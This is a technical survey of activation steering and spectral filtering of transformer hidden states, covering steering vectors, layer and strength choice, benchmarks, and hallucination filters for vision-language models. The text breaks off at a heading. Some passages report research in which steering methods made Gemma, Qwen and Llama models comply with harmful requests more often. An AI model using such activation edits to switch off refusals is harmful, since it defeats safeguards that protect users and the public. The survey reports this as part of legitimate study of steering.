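# Activation steering by spectral filtering: suppressing unwanted components of a model's hidden states without retraining

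## Hidden states and spectral filters: the background

Activation steering methods change how a neural network behaves by altering the vectors it computes as it runs, without further training. Spectral filtering is a form of activation steering that borrows from signal processing. To remove hiss from a recording, an engineer splits the sound into frequencies, turns down those that contain the hiss, and converts the result back into sound. A spectral filter does much the same to the model's vectors. It re-expresses them in coordinates where an unwanted behaviour is partly separate from everything else, reduces the coordinates associated with that behaviour, and converts the result back. Researchers have used such filters to target hallucination (output that the input or the facts do not support), social bias and other faults of language models.

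### From tokens to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every layer the model holds one vector per token, called the token's hidden state or activation and written h. LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Hallucination Detection*).

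Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, give the two updates, which in slightly simplified notation are:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + FFN(Norm(h′))

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The attention block moves information between tokens, so it also takes in the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the short formula omits. The block consists of several heads that run in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as weighting the positions up to the current one, gathering information from them and adding the result to the current token's vector. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next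 token (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025).

Neither block overwrites h; each adds a vector to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write out the sum between two depths l and L:

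x_L = x_l + (output of layer l) + … + (output of layer L−1)

The term x_l reaches the deeper layer unchanged, so whatever an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

Elhage and colleagues also infer from this additive structure that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, would not change the model's behaviour. No single number in h, such as the 17th, therefore has special status, and an analyst can choose other coordinates. The argument ignores normalisation, and the models Elhage and colleagues analysed had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the additive formula schematic, but keeps it because so many components add their outputs to one common vector.

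### Projection, covariance and modes

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, h = (3, 1), and take two new directions, q_1 = (0.8, 0.6) and q_2 = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and they stand at right angles. The coefficient of h along a direction is the dot product of the two vectors:

along q_1: 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3

along q_2: −0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = −1

Multiplying a direction by its coefficient gives the projection of h onto that direction. Here the projections are (2.4, 1.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which add up to h = (3, 1), so the coefficients (3, −1) represent the same hidden state in other coordinates.

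In practice, the directions are eigenvectors of a covariance matrix computed from data. For a collection of vectors x with mean μ, the covariance matrix is the average of the outer products (x − μ)(x − μ)^T, a square table showing how strongly each pair of entries varies together. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix can always be chosen to form perpendicular axes, and each eigenvalue λ_j equals the variance of the data along its eigenvector q_j. Each q_j is called a mode, and the coordinates along the modes are called the transform domain.

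In *Suppressing VLM Hallucinations with Spectral Representation Filtering*, Ali, Zoabi and Wolf (2025) use calibration pairs to find modes associated with hallucination. Each pair contains a truthful caption and a caption with invented objects for the same image. For each pair, they average the hidden states over the tokens of each caption, then subtract the truthful average from the hallucinated one to get a difference d. They average the outer products d d^T over all pairs to get the hallucination covariance Σ_H.

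Calling Σ_H a covariance is a little loose, because its formula does not subtract the mean difference. In *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean for truthful hidden states but not for the differences. If two calibration pairs both give d = (2.4, 1.8), the true covariance is zero because the differences do not vary, but Σ_H has eigenvalue 9 along q_1 = (0.8, 0.6) and 0 along q_2. Σ_H includes both the constant shift between hallucinated and truthful hidden states and the scatter around that shift. A mode with a large eigenvalue may therefore be mostly the average difference, which simpler methods use on its own as a steering vector.

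A hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 modes, but N pairs can give at most N eigenvalues above zero. With a few hundred pairs, most modes therefore have no measured hallucination variance.

### Three steps and one matrix

A spectral filter first computes the coefficients of h along the modes, then multiplies each coefficient by a factor g_j, the gain, and finally adds the modes back together in their new proportions. If the matrix Q holds the modes as its columns, the steps are Q^T, diag(g) and Q, and they collapse into one matrix:

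F = Q diag(g) Q^T

*The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012) uses the same form for data on networks, such as networks of roads or sensors. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from the network replace the sine waves used for audio.

Let q_1 be the unwanted mode in the example. A gain of 0.1 on q_1 and 1 on q_2 turns the coefficients (3, −1) into (0.3, −1), so the filtered hidden state is 0.3 × (0.8, 0.6) − (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, −0.62). A gain of 0 on q_1 leaves (0.6, −0.8). Both entries of h change a good deal even though the coefficient along q_2 is still −1, so comparing only the entries before and after doesn't show how selective the filter is.

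A filter whose gains are only 0 or 1 is a hard projection. Ali and colleagues write it as I − V V^T, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of V are the modes to delete. For a single mode r of length 1 it becomes h − r r^T h, which Nguyen and colleagues list among the standard steering methods as directional ablation. A soft filter has gains that vary smoothly between 0 and 1. The soft gain in the 2025 paper is

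g_j = 1 / (1 + αλ_j)

where α sets the strength. With α = 1 and the eigenvalues 9 and 0 from the two toy pairs, it yields exactly the gains 0.1 and 1 used above.

This formula predates language models. Shuman and colleagues derive it by denoising a signal y, which they do by finding the signal f that minimises ‖f − y‖² + γ f^T L f. The first term penalises departures from the data, and the second penalises roughness, because the matrix L has large eigenvalues for modes that change sharply between neighbouring points. The problem reduces to one unknown along each eigenvector of L, with the solution f_j = y_j / (1 + γλ_j), where λ_j is the eigenvalue. A larger γ removes more of the rapid variation, which *Graph Filters for Signal Processing and Machine Learning on Graphs* (2022) describes as making the filter "more low-pass".

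The algebra is the same with Σ_H in place of L and α in place of γ. The soft-filtered hidden state is then the best compromise between staying close to h and having little weight on the modes that differ most between hallucinated and truthful captions. But the formula penalizes departures from h equally in every direction, regardless of what else a mode is useful for. A direction that carries both hallucination and useful content therefore loses both in the same proportion.

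The choice between a hard projection and a soft filter depends on how each treats modes near the cutoff. A hard projection deletes a set number of modes, so it can remove one of two modes with almost equal eigenvalues and leave the other intact. Small errors in the calibration data can change which one it removes. A soft filter gives two such modes almost equal gains, but it doesn't fully remove the unwanted component (in the example, 0.3 of the coefficient remains), and it weakens every mode with an eigenvalue above zero, at least slightly. Neither method can amplify a mode, since no gain exceeds 1.

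### Features, tokens and layers

The filter described so far works across the features of one hidden state, which are the numbers in a single vector. Other researchers apply the word "spectral" to different axes. A text's hidden states at one layer form a table with one row per token and one column per feature. A feature filter treats each row separately, whereas Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, filter along the columns. They express one feature's values from the first token to the last as a sum of cosine waves, set some of the waves to zero and convert back. Here a mode is a wave, and its frequency is the rate at which the feature changes along the text. Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026), in *The Hidden States Cookbook*, do this with a Fourier transform, which is closely related to the cosine version, and keep the lowest 40% of frequencies.

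*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also analyzes variation across tokens, but treats the tokens as a network linked by attention weights. In this network, low frequency means that strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states, however far apart they are in the text.

A third axis is the model's depth. Li and colleagues follow one feature from layer to layer and take the Fourier transform of that series, so frequency is how fast the feature fluctuates with depth. They use the result to detect hallucinations and do not filter anything.

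These meanings are not interchangeable. The modes of a covariance matrix have variances, not frequencies, and a "high" mode in Σ_H is one with a large difference between the two kinds of caption. A Fourier transform across the features would make little sense because their order is arbitrary. Shuffling them is a special case of the rotation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Tokens and layers do have an order, but a transform over a whole text needs the last token before it can filter the first, so it suits classifying finished text better than generating new text.

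### Merging a filter into the weights

A feature filter also has a practical advantage. The feed-forward block computes

FFN(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where W_in expands the vector, σ is a simple nonlinear function, W_out brings the result back to the size of the hidden state, and b_in and b_out are constant offsets. Filtering the output of a weight matrix W gives F(Wx). Since matrix products can be regrouped, F(Wx) = (FW)x. One can therefore compute FW_out once, store it in place of W_out and run the model as before, with no extra operation per token. Ali and colleagues make this replacement in layers 16 to 32 of 32-layer models. (Their 2025 paper prints the dimensions of W_out the wrong way round, so that the product would not exist; the 2026 paper has them right.) A filter along the tokens offers no such shortcut, because W_out only ever multiplies one token's vector at a time.

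The regrouping is exact if the filter also multiplies the block's offset b_out, when there is one, and nothing nonlinear stands between W_out and the residual stream. Nguyen and colleagues note that some transformers normalise after a block as well as before it, and that a merged filter behaves differently in those models. Suppose the normalisation rescales the block's output to length 1. Without the filter, it changes the coefficients (3, −1) to about (0.95, −0.32). With the merged filter, the coefficients are (0.3, −1) before normalisation and about (0.29, −0.96) after it. The unwanted part shrinks by a factor of three instead of the intended ten, and the part that should have stayed the same triples.

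Even where merging is exact, the merged filter acts only on what the edited layer adds. Suppose the residual stream already carries (4, 3), which is 5 units of q_1, and the layer adds h = (3, 1), which contains 3 more. The merged filter cuts the 3 to 0.3, so the stream leaves the layer with 5.3 units of the unwanted mode instead of 8. A filter on the whole hidden state would have left 0.8. Merging therefore changes the hidden state less, and this remains true over many layers because each layer's contribution is filtered only once. Applying the full filter at three successive layers would multiply the unwanted content already in the stream by 0.1 three times, leaving a thousandth of it.

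Ali and colleagues estimate their modes from hidden states, which contain everything the stream has accumulated, but their edit applies only to a single block's output. Their statement that the edit amounts to applying the estimator "in representation space" is therefore too strong. A mode's large eigenvalue at layer 20 may come mostly from layer 10, which the edit does not change. The attention blocks also keep their original weights in every layer, so they can add the same direction again.

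Some newer models have several residual streams instead of one. In the transformers in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each block takes in a weighted mixture of parallel streams and distributes its output among them, while a further matrix mixes the streams themselves. Merging still works because each block still produces one vector of the usual size, but it is less obvious which hidden state to calibrate on. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that their average cosine similarity after the first layer was 0.40 (1 would mean the same direction), so modes estimated on one stream may not fit another. They also found that the streams hardly mix in the later half of the network. Switching off the mixing in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%, compared with 41% for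 layers 0 to 21. Earlier content therefore passes through the deeper layers almost unchanged. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) reports that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. Ali and colleagues tested their filters on single-stream models.

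## Steering with a single direction

Most activation steering uses a single direction, the steering vector v, whereas a spectral filter can act on thousands of modes at once. Steering with v requires deciding how to estimate it, which operation to perform, and where and how strongly to apply it. These decisions also arise with every spectral filter.

### Building the vector

The usual recipe is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on texts that show some behaviour and on others that do not, records a hidden state for each text at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

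v = (mean h with the behaviour) − (mean h without it)

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) then divides v by its length, so that the strength s alone determines the size of the edit. From here on, v has length 1.

With matched calibration pairs, the vector before rescaling is the average of the differences d. Σ_H contains both this constant shift and the scatter around it.

### Adding, removing and rotating

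There are three standard ways to use v:

adding: h′ = h + s v

removing: h′ = h − (v·h) v

rotating: h′ = ‖h‖ (c v + √(1 − c²) w)

In the last formula, c is the desired cosine between the new hidden state and v, and w is the unit vector along what remains of h after removing its component along v. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023, and Arditi and colleagues introduced directional removal in 2024. Most of the work on rotation dates from 2025 and 2026.

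Removing the component along v is the simplest hard filter, a projection that deletes only that mode. It subtracts whatever component the hidden state has along v, so a state with none is unchanged. Adding s v is not a filter in this sense, because no set of gains can turn the zero vector into s v.

In the earlier example, v = (0.8, 0.6), and the hidden state (3, 1) has coefficients 3 along v and −1 along the perpendicular direction. Adding −3v changes the coefficients to (0, −1), as removal does. A second hidden state with coefficients (0, −1) has none of the unwanted component, so removal leaves it unchanged, but adding −3v changes its coefficients to (−3, −1). An addition large enough to correct the inputs with the most of the unwanted component therefore gives inputs that had none an equally large component in the opposite direction.

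Addition can produce a behaviour that was absent, which a filter with gains of at most 1 cannot do. But one shift may not suit every input. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the hidden states with the desired behaviour form two clusters, one on either side of the starting states. The difference in means points between the clusters, so adding it at any strength reaches neither. The paper's alternative moves each hidden state toward nearby examples of the target behaviour. This made Gemma and Qwen models comply with harmful requests more often than addition did, and a Llama model about equally often.

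Rotation keeps the length of h fixed, so eliminating the component c enlarges the rest of the state. The example state has length 3.16, and rotating it until c = 0 gives coefficients (0, −3.16). The second coefficient should have stayed at −1, but its magnitude has more than tripled. Removal leaves it at −1. The next block normalises the hidden state before using it, so it gets the same input from either method. The methods differ only in the size of the edited state relative to what later layers add to the stream.

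### Layer, token position and strength

An edit at one layer carries forward to every later layer, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, so many methods edit only one. They usually choose a layer in the middle of the network or later. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, steers at layer 40 so that half the network remains to process the edit. Steering at a poor layer can be worse than not steering at all, according to Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) in *TopoSteer*.

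Researchers disagree about how to find a good layer. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use v as a classifier at each layer and steer only where it separates the two sets of texts with an F1 score above 0.7. *TopoSteer* rejects separability as a criterion and scores a layer by how widely the individual differences d spread out, measured as the length of the shortest tree of straight lines connecting them. There may be no single best layer for all inputs. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a small example with four inputs, two of which respond best at layer 1 and two at layer 2, while steering at the wrong layer moves the output away from the target. This proves that the best layer can differ between inputs, but doesn't show how common that is.

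When several layers are edited, a vector measured at layer 20 of the unedited model no longer fits once an edit at layer 10 changes the input to layer 20. Nguyen and colleagues, in their paper on feedback controllers, describe computing the vectors in layer order, each with the earlier edits already in place. When they did this in Qwen2.5-3B and in a randomly initialised 150-layer model, the gap between the two sets of texts shrank from layer to layer but levelled off before reaching zero. They compare this to a controller that reacts only to the current error, and they remove most of the remaining gap by adding a term that accumulates past errors.

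Methods differ in how many tokens they edit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* adds the vector at every position. *VERS* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning, adds it only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning, and in its smallest model only from the 256th generated token onward. It also scales the vector to the hidden state, and in the smallest model the two have the same norm.

In all the steering methods whose strength Wu and colleagues varied, a larger s made answers less relevant to the user's instruction. The target concept became more prominent at first, but in the earlier layers it faded again when s grew too large. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that raising the strength of an "evil" vector inevitably lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A fixed s is also too weak for some inputs and too strong for others, so Vogels and colleagues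 chose, for each token, the largest s that keeps the steered state within the range of 95% of the examples with the target behaviour. Over seven datasets and six models, their method had an average rank of 1.67 out of four, against 2.52 and 3.07 for two fixed strengths. Those tests scored single-token answers, which are too short to show much of the disruption that steering can cause.

### Where the activations come from

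The choice of source text gets less attention but may matter as much as anything above. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) always added the vector, with the same search over layers and strengths, and changed only the hidden states used to build it. They tried to make three models mention a given thing, adopt a style, refuse requests or talk nonsense. For emoji-filled answers, for example, the source could be an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, the same text with an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. From each source they took either the last token's hidden state or the average over all tokens. They counted a steered answer as a success if it showed the behaviour and was still readable.

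| Source text | Hidden state used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | last token | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | mean | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | last token | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | mean | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | last token | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
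| Answer only | mean | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

The vector works best when it is taken from the prompt alone, which contains no example of the behaviour, and worst when it is taken from the answer alone. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector comes from the moment when the model is about to produce the behaviour, not from text where the behaviour has already appeared. The first and last rows are not entirely comparable, because the answer-only text also lacks the instruction. The last-token rows for "prompt only" and "prompt and answer" are a better test because both include the instruction, and success still falls from 0.476 to 0.248 once the answer has been written.

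Averaging hidden states over a prompt and its answer still works well. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model writing in a certain style is also preparing to continue in that style, so the average includes some of the useful signal. To test this, they estimated a "preparation" direction from states just before the behaviour and removed it from the answer-based vectors. Success with the prompt-and-answer average fell from 0.521 to 0.305 on Gemma and from 0.527 to 0.334 on Qwen.

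Each of these scores is the best from a grid of layers and strengths, so it overstates what a user would get from one setting chosen in advance. The order of the best and worst sources stayed the same when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on separate questions. They tested only addition, but the result is also relevant to filters because Ali and colleagues average hidden states over the tokens of finished captions, which is closer to the answer-based sources than to the last token of a prompt.

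Source texts can also differ in ways unrelated to the behaviour. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced such a difference by drawing about 90% of their examples from one topic. The resulting vector pointed mostly along the topic direction (cosine 0.849), and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the known topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

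In practice, researchers don't have a list of the unwanted topics, so Xenos and colleagues apply a hard filter to the steering vector itself. They measure how hidden states scatter for the target concept, subtract the average scatter for the other concepts, and keep only the leading eigenvectors of the result. This tends to remove directions along which the other concepts vary more than the target. The filtered vector scored 0.543 on the skewed data without using topic labels.

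Ye and colleagues get a cleaner vector by matching the source texts more closely. They subtract from each prompt's hidden state the state for a prompt with the same final question and unfinished answer, but without the instruction or examples that call for the behaviour. Using these matched prompts instead of ordinary negative examples raised success with averaged vectors from 0.601 to 0.863 on Gemma, from 0.584 to 0.725 on Qwen and from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama. These gains are larger than most gains from refining the edit itself.

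### Angle, length and collateral damage

Adding s v changes both the direction and the length of the hidden state. The same s turns a short hidden state much further than a long one. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from hidden states. Rescaling every hidden state to length 1 hardly affected accuracy, and classifiers given only the length did little better than chance, so the information about these concepts is in the direction.

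Steering can work better when it lengthens the hidden state as well as rotating it. In the second half of their study, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated hidden states to a fixed cosine with v and then multiplied the length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. At a cosine of 0.7, a strong edit, lengthening the state by 20% lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with leaving the length unchanged. The intended effect on the output changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

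Their explanation is that strong rotation crowds out other information. If a hidden state starts perpendicular to v, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 without changing its length shrinks everything else in it to √(1 − 0.7²), or 71% of its former size. Lengthening the result by 20% raises this to 86%. Adding v until the cosine reaches 0.7 leaves everything else unchanged and increases the total length by 40%, and it also gave lower perplexity than strict rotation.

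But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the next block normalises the hidden state, so its input is the same whatever the state's length. The extra length matters only later, when it makes the edited state larger relative to what the remaining layers add. Part of the benefit may therefore come from reducing the influence of later layers that handle an unusual input poorly.

Aparin and Gaintseva treat all directions other than v alike. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that some are more costly to disturb than others. They define the collateral damage of an edit as

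(h′ − h)^T Σ (h′ − h)

where Σ is the average of h h^T over ordinary text. Their method, COAST, looks for the h′ with the least damage among all those with the required length and the required cosine with v. If Σ treats every direction equally, the answer is plain rotation. Otherwise there is no simple formula, and COAST starts from the rotated state and improves it in small steps, which slows text generation by 0.9% to 4.0% compared with no steering.

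The soft filter lacks this weighting by ordinary use, but the weighting adds little in practice. The experiments tested whether steering could make a model comply with harmful requests while keeping its accuracy on ordinary tasks. At the same success rate, COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than addition, but plain rotation achieved nearly all of that gain. On Llama-3.2-3B, COAST's best case, its success rate averaged over a range of angles was 54.8%, compared with 52.7% for plain rotation. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was 6.9%, compared with 7.6%. Average accuracy never differed between the two methods by more than about a third of a percentage point.

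Nguyen and colleagues also report that damage predicts lost accuracy, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks. The points in that comparison come from different steering strengths, and stronger steering both raises damage and lowers accuracy, so the unweighted distance between h and h′ might predict accuracy just as well.

The two methods have a deeper disagreement about which directions to penalize most. Suppose ordinary hidden states are centred on zero, with variance 100 along one direction and variance 1 along another. COAST multiplies the squared distance moved by the variance, so a move of 5 units has a penalty of 2,500 along the first direction and 25 along the second. This assumes that directions with a lot of activity carry a lot of information. Vogels and colleagues divide by the variance instead, which gives penalties of 0.25 and 25. They assume that a state far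 out along a rarely used direction is unlike anything the later layers have processed before. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they lead to opposite edits.

### Steering compared with prompting

A user who wants different behaviour can also just ask for it. AxBench, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, compares the two approaches on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The steered model answers an ordinary instruction, such as how to care for a wooden table, while working in an unrelated concept, such as the formatting of numbers. A language model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

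score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A single 0 makes the score 0, so a method can't compensate for broken sentences by mentioning the concept more often.

In the original 2025 results, prompting averaged 0.894 for steering, fine-tuning methods scored between 0.615 and 0.741, and difference in means averaged 0.239. But difference in means was the best method for detecting whether a text contained a concept, scoring 0.942 where 1 is perfect. A linear classifier scored 0.940 at detection but 0.098 when Wu and colleagues used its direction for steering. A direction that separates two kinds of text therefore does not necessarily control which kind the model writes. The same may be true of modes that a filter selects because they separate truthful from hallucinated captions.

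Later work has mostly confirmed the gap between prompting and steering on this kind of task. In *MAxBench* (2026), prompting scored 1.38 on the AxBench measure and difference in means scored 0.69. The filtered vector of Xenos and colleagues narrowed the gap, scoring 0.84 against 1.03 for prompting on Gemma-2-9B. On the same model, however, it beat prompting at inducing emotions (89.4 against 76.7 out of 100) and personality traits (82.4 against 70.4). It also beat prompting on a test of truthfulness (92.2 against 71.9), where prompting did worse than no intervention. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept but used a single short instruction as the prompt.

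The first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench was FLAS, from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*. An earlier learned method, HyperSteer, had come out narrowly ahead of prompting on concepts from its training data (0.742 against 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B) but well behind on new ones (0.608 against 0.762). In place of a fixed vector, FLAS has a small network that reads the current hidden state and a written description of the concept, and outputs a direction u in which to move. It takes three steps and recomputes the direction each time:

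h_next = h + (T/3) u(h, t, concept)

T sets the overall strength, and t is how far the state has moved along the path. If u were constant, the three steps would add up to T u, which is ordinary activation addition.

On concepts absent from its training data, FLAS clearly beat prompting on Gemma-2-2B, scoring 1.015 against 0.762, and roughly matched it on Gemma-2-9B, scoring 1.113 against 1.091. The 0.022 lead on the larger model is smaller than the uncertainty from testing on 100 concepts, which Jin and colleagues put at about 0.04 either way for the smaller model. They also took the prompting scores from earlier papers, which used a different sample of concepts.

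Jin and colleagues found that the paths FLAS learns are curved and differ from token to token, which they take as evidence that good steering needs more than a single straight push. A one-step version tests this more directly. It scored 0.837, lower than the full method but still above prompting. Much of the advantage over a fixed vector therefore comes from adapting the push to the input and from the amount of training. FLAS was trained on about 16,000 concepts, and it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 to overtake prompting.

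That training also sets FLAS apart from the other methods in this section. The language model's weights stay fixed, but gradient descent trains an added network with 98 million parameters for the smaller Gemma model and 255 million for the larger. With this network, generating each token takes 1.4 to 1.5 times as long, while adding a fixed vector adds almost no time.

AxBench scores methods on adding a concept, whereas a filter is meant to remove one, so neither prompting's lead nor FLAS's success establishes how well filters work. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also points out that the benchmark checks for side effects only through instruction following and fluency, which means it can miss hallucinations. In one of the examples that Jin and colleagues present as a success, the concept is numerical references and the question is why city dwellers cannot see the stars. The steered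 answer attributes a count of 181,000 artificial lights to a US government agency and adds a $1,200 figure for environmental damage, neither of which makes sense. It scored 1.2, while the prompted answer, which left out the numbers, scored 0.

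## Removing or damping hallucination directions in vision-language models

A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder, which converts an image into vectors. A projection layer maps these vectors to the size of the language model's hidden states, and the language model processes them together with the text. Such models often mention objects that are not in the image, which is called object hallucination. Nullu and SRF (Spectral Representation Filtering) are filters designed to reduce it. Both start from pairs of captions and edit the later half of the network, but Nullu deletes a few directions, while SRF damps many to different degrees. Comparing them is therefore a way to test hard filtering (deletion) against soft filtering (damping).

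Models tend to invent objects that are common or that the preceding words suggest. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, show a caption that adds a fork to a plate of broccoli. A model given only the preceding words also predicted a fork, but a model given only the image did not. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that about half of the objects invented by four vision-language models were among the ten most common in the image collection. Both filters are based on the assumption that these tendencies shift the hidden states in a few consistent directions.

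### Measuring object hallucination

CHAIR, the caption test that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, uses images from MSCOCO, a collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. A program matches the words of a caption to these objects through a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It then checks whether each object appears in the image's labels or in the captions that people wrote for it. There are two scores, both usually given as percentages:

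CHAIR_S = captions with an invented object / all captions

CHAIR_I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

If a caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, but the image has no bench, CHAIR_I for that caption is 33%, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated in CHAIR_S.

Neither score penalises omissions, so a model can lower its CHAIR_S by mentioning fewer objects. The wording of the request also affects CHAIR_S. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", its captions became 41% longer and its CHAIR_S rose from 32.7 to 62.7.

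Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a more stable test, in which models answer yes-or-no questions such as whether there is a chair in the image. Each of 500 images has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are random in the first version of the test, common ones in the second ("popular"), and ones that often appear alongside the objects in the image in the third ("adversarial"). The main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. Some early models came close to doing that, including LLaVA, which answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions.

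### Nullu: deleting a few directions

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, take their calibration pairs from LURE, a dataset that gives a truthful and a hallucinated caption for each image. They describe the hallucinated caption as an edited copy of the truthful one, in which GPT-3.5 has replaced some objects with ones that a model is likely to invent. For each layer from 16 to 32, the method then has five steps:

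1. Run the model on the image with each caption, and average the hidden states over the tokens.
2. Subtract the truthful average from the hallucinated one to get the difference d, and stack the differences for all N pairs as the rows of a matrix E.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition E = U S V^T. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, in order of how much of the differences lies along each.
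4. Keep the first k columns, V_k, which Yang and colleagues call the HalluSpace.
5. Replace the feed-forward weights W with (I − V_k V_k^T) W.

Yang and colleagues chose the layers and k by trying different values. They used k = 4 for LLaVA-1.5 and 8 for MiniGPT-4. For mPLUG-Owl2 they used 32 on CHAIR and 16 on POPE. Even the largest value, 32, is under 1% of the 4,096 directions in a hidden state.

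The formula in step 5 is ambiguous because its effect depends on whether hidden states are written as columns or rows. If they are columns, the projection acts on the output of W. Yang and colleagues use rows in their analysis, in which case it acts on the input to W. *VCE* (2026), a later method with the same decomposition, puts the projection on the other side of W. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by projecting the hidden state itself at every generated token, which also filters what earlier layers have added.

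To see what V_k contains, Yang and colleagues compared its directions with the vectors that LLaVA-1.5 uses to score output tokens. The closest words were mostly terms of layout, such as "background", "left", "nearby", "position" and "another", and hardly any were names of objects. The model also used these words often when the image was distorted, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the HalluSpace represents the language model's default tendencies, which dominate its output when the image is unclear. An alternative explanation is that long captions use these words to introduce the next object, as in "another chair is in the background", so suppressing them could reduce errors by making the model stop listing objects.

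The evidence on this second explanation is mixed. Yang and colleagues ran a version of POPE that looks for the objects in the model's own captions. After editing, LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 63.6% of the real objects it was checked for, compared with 64.1% before, and the other two models mentioned slightly more, so the captions had not become emptier. But when Ali and colleagues (2026) applied Nullu to a newer model, Gemma3-4B, the average number of objects per caption fell from 8.21 to 7.37. CHAIR_S fell from 35.7 to 31.1, while CHAIR_I fell only from 8.0 to 7.7. Multiplying objects per caption by CHAIR_I gives about 0.66 invented objects per caption before the edit and 0.57 after. Roughly three-quarters of that reduction comes from mentioning fewer objects of any kind.

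Yang and colleagues also tried to confirm that the HalluSpace represents hallucination. They took 100 test images on which Nullu had corrected the caption, computed the change in hidden states between the original and edited models, and scaled each change to length 1. The projections of these changes onto the four directions had an average length of 0.27 to 0.39, depending on the layer, about ten times that of random vectors. This test is circular because the edit removes those four directions, so it necessarily changes the hidden states along them. The random baseline also follows from geometry, since a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has a projection of length about √(4/4096) = 0.03 onto any four orthogonal directions. A better test would use the difference in hidden states between truthful and hallucinated captions that the unedited model writes.

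That difference may not match the calibration data. *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination* (2026) points out that Nullu derives its directions from captions fed to the model, whereas hallucinations arise while the model chooses between candidate tokens. Ye and colleagues' results for steering vectors support this objection, which applies equally to SRF.

Yang and colleagues connect Nullu to DPO (direct preference optimisation), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a simplified model that predicts one token, they show that the DPO gradient contains the difference between the two hidden states, which Nullu is designed to remove. But the gradient has a second term, which depends on the difference between the two output tokens. Nullu has no equivalent term and does not depend on which token a direction makes more likely.

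### SRF: damping in proportion to variance

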